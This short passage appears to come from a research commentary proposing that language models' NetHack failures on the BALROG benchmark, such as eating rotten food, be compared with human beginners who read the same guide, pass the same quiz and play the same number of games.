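
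Researchers could easily compare the models with human beginners. The beginners would read a NetHack guide, answer BALROG's five quiz questions, and play their first five games with the same history of observations that the models had. If beginners who pass the quiz eat rotten food as often as the models did, the failure has more to do with learning a game from a guide than with language models. The beginners could then play five more games to show how much of their gap a little practice closes.
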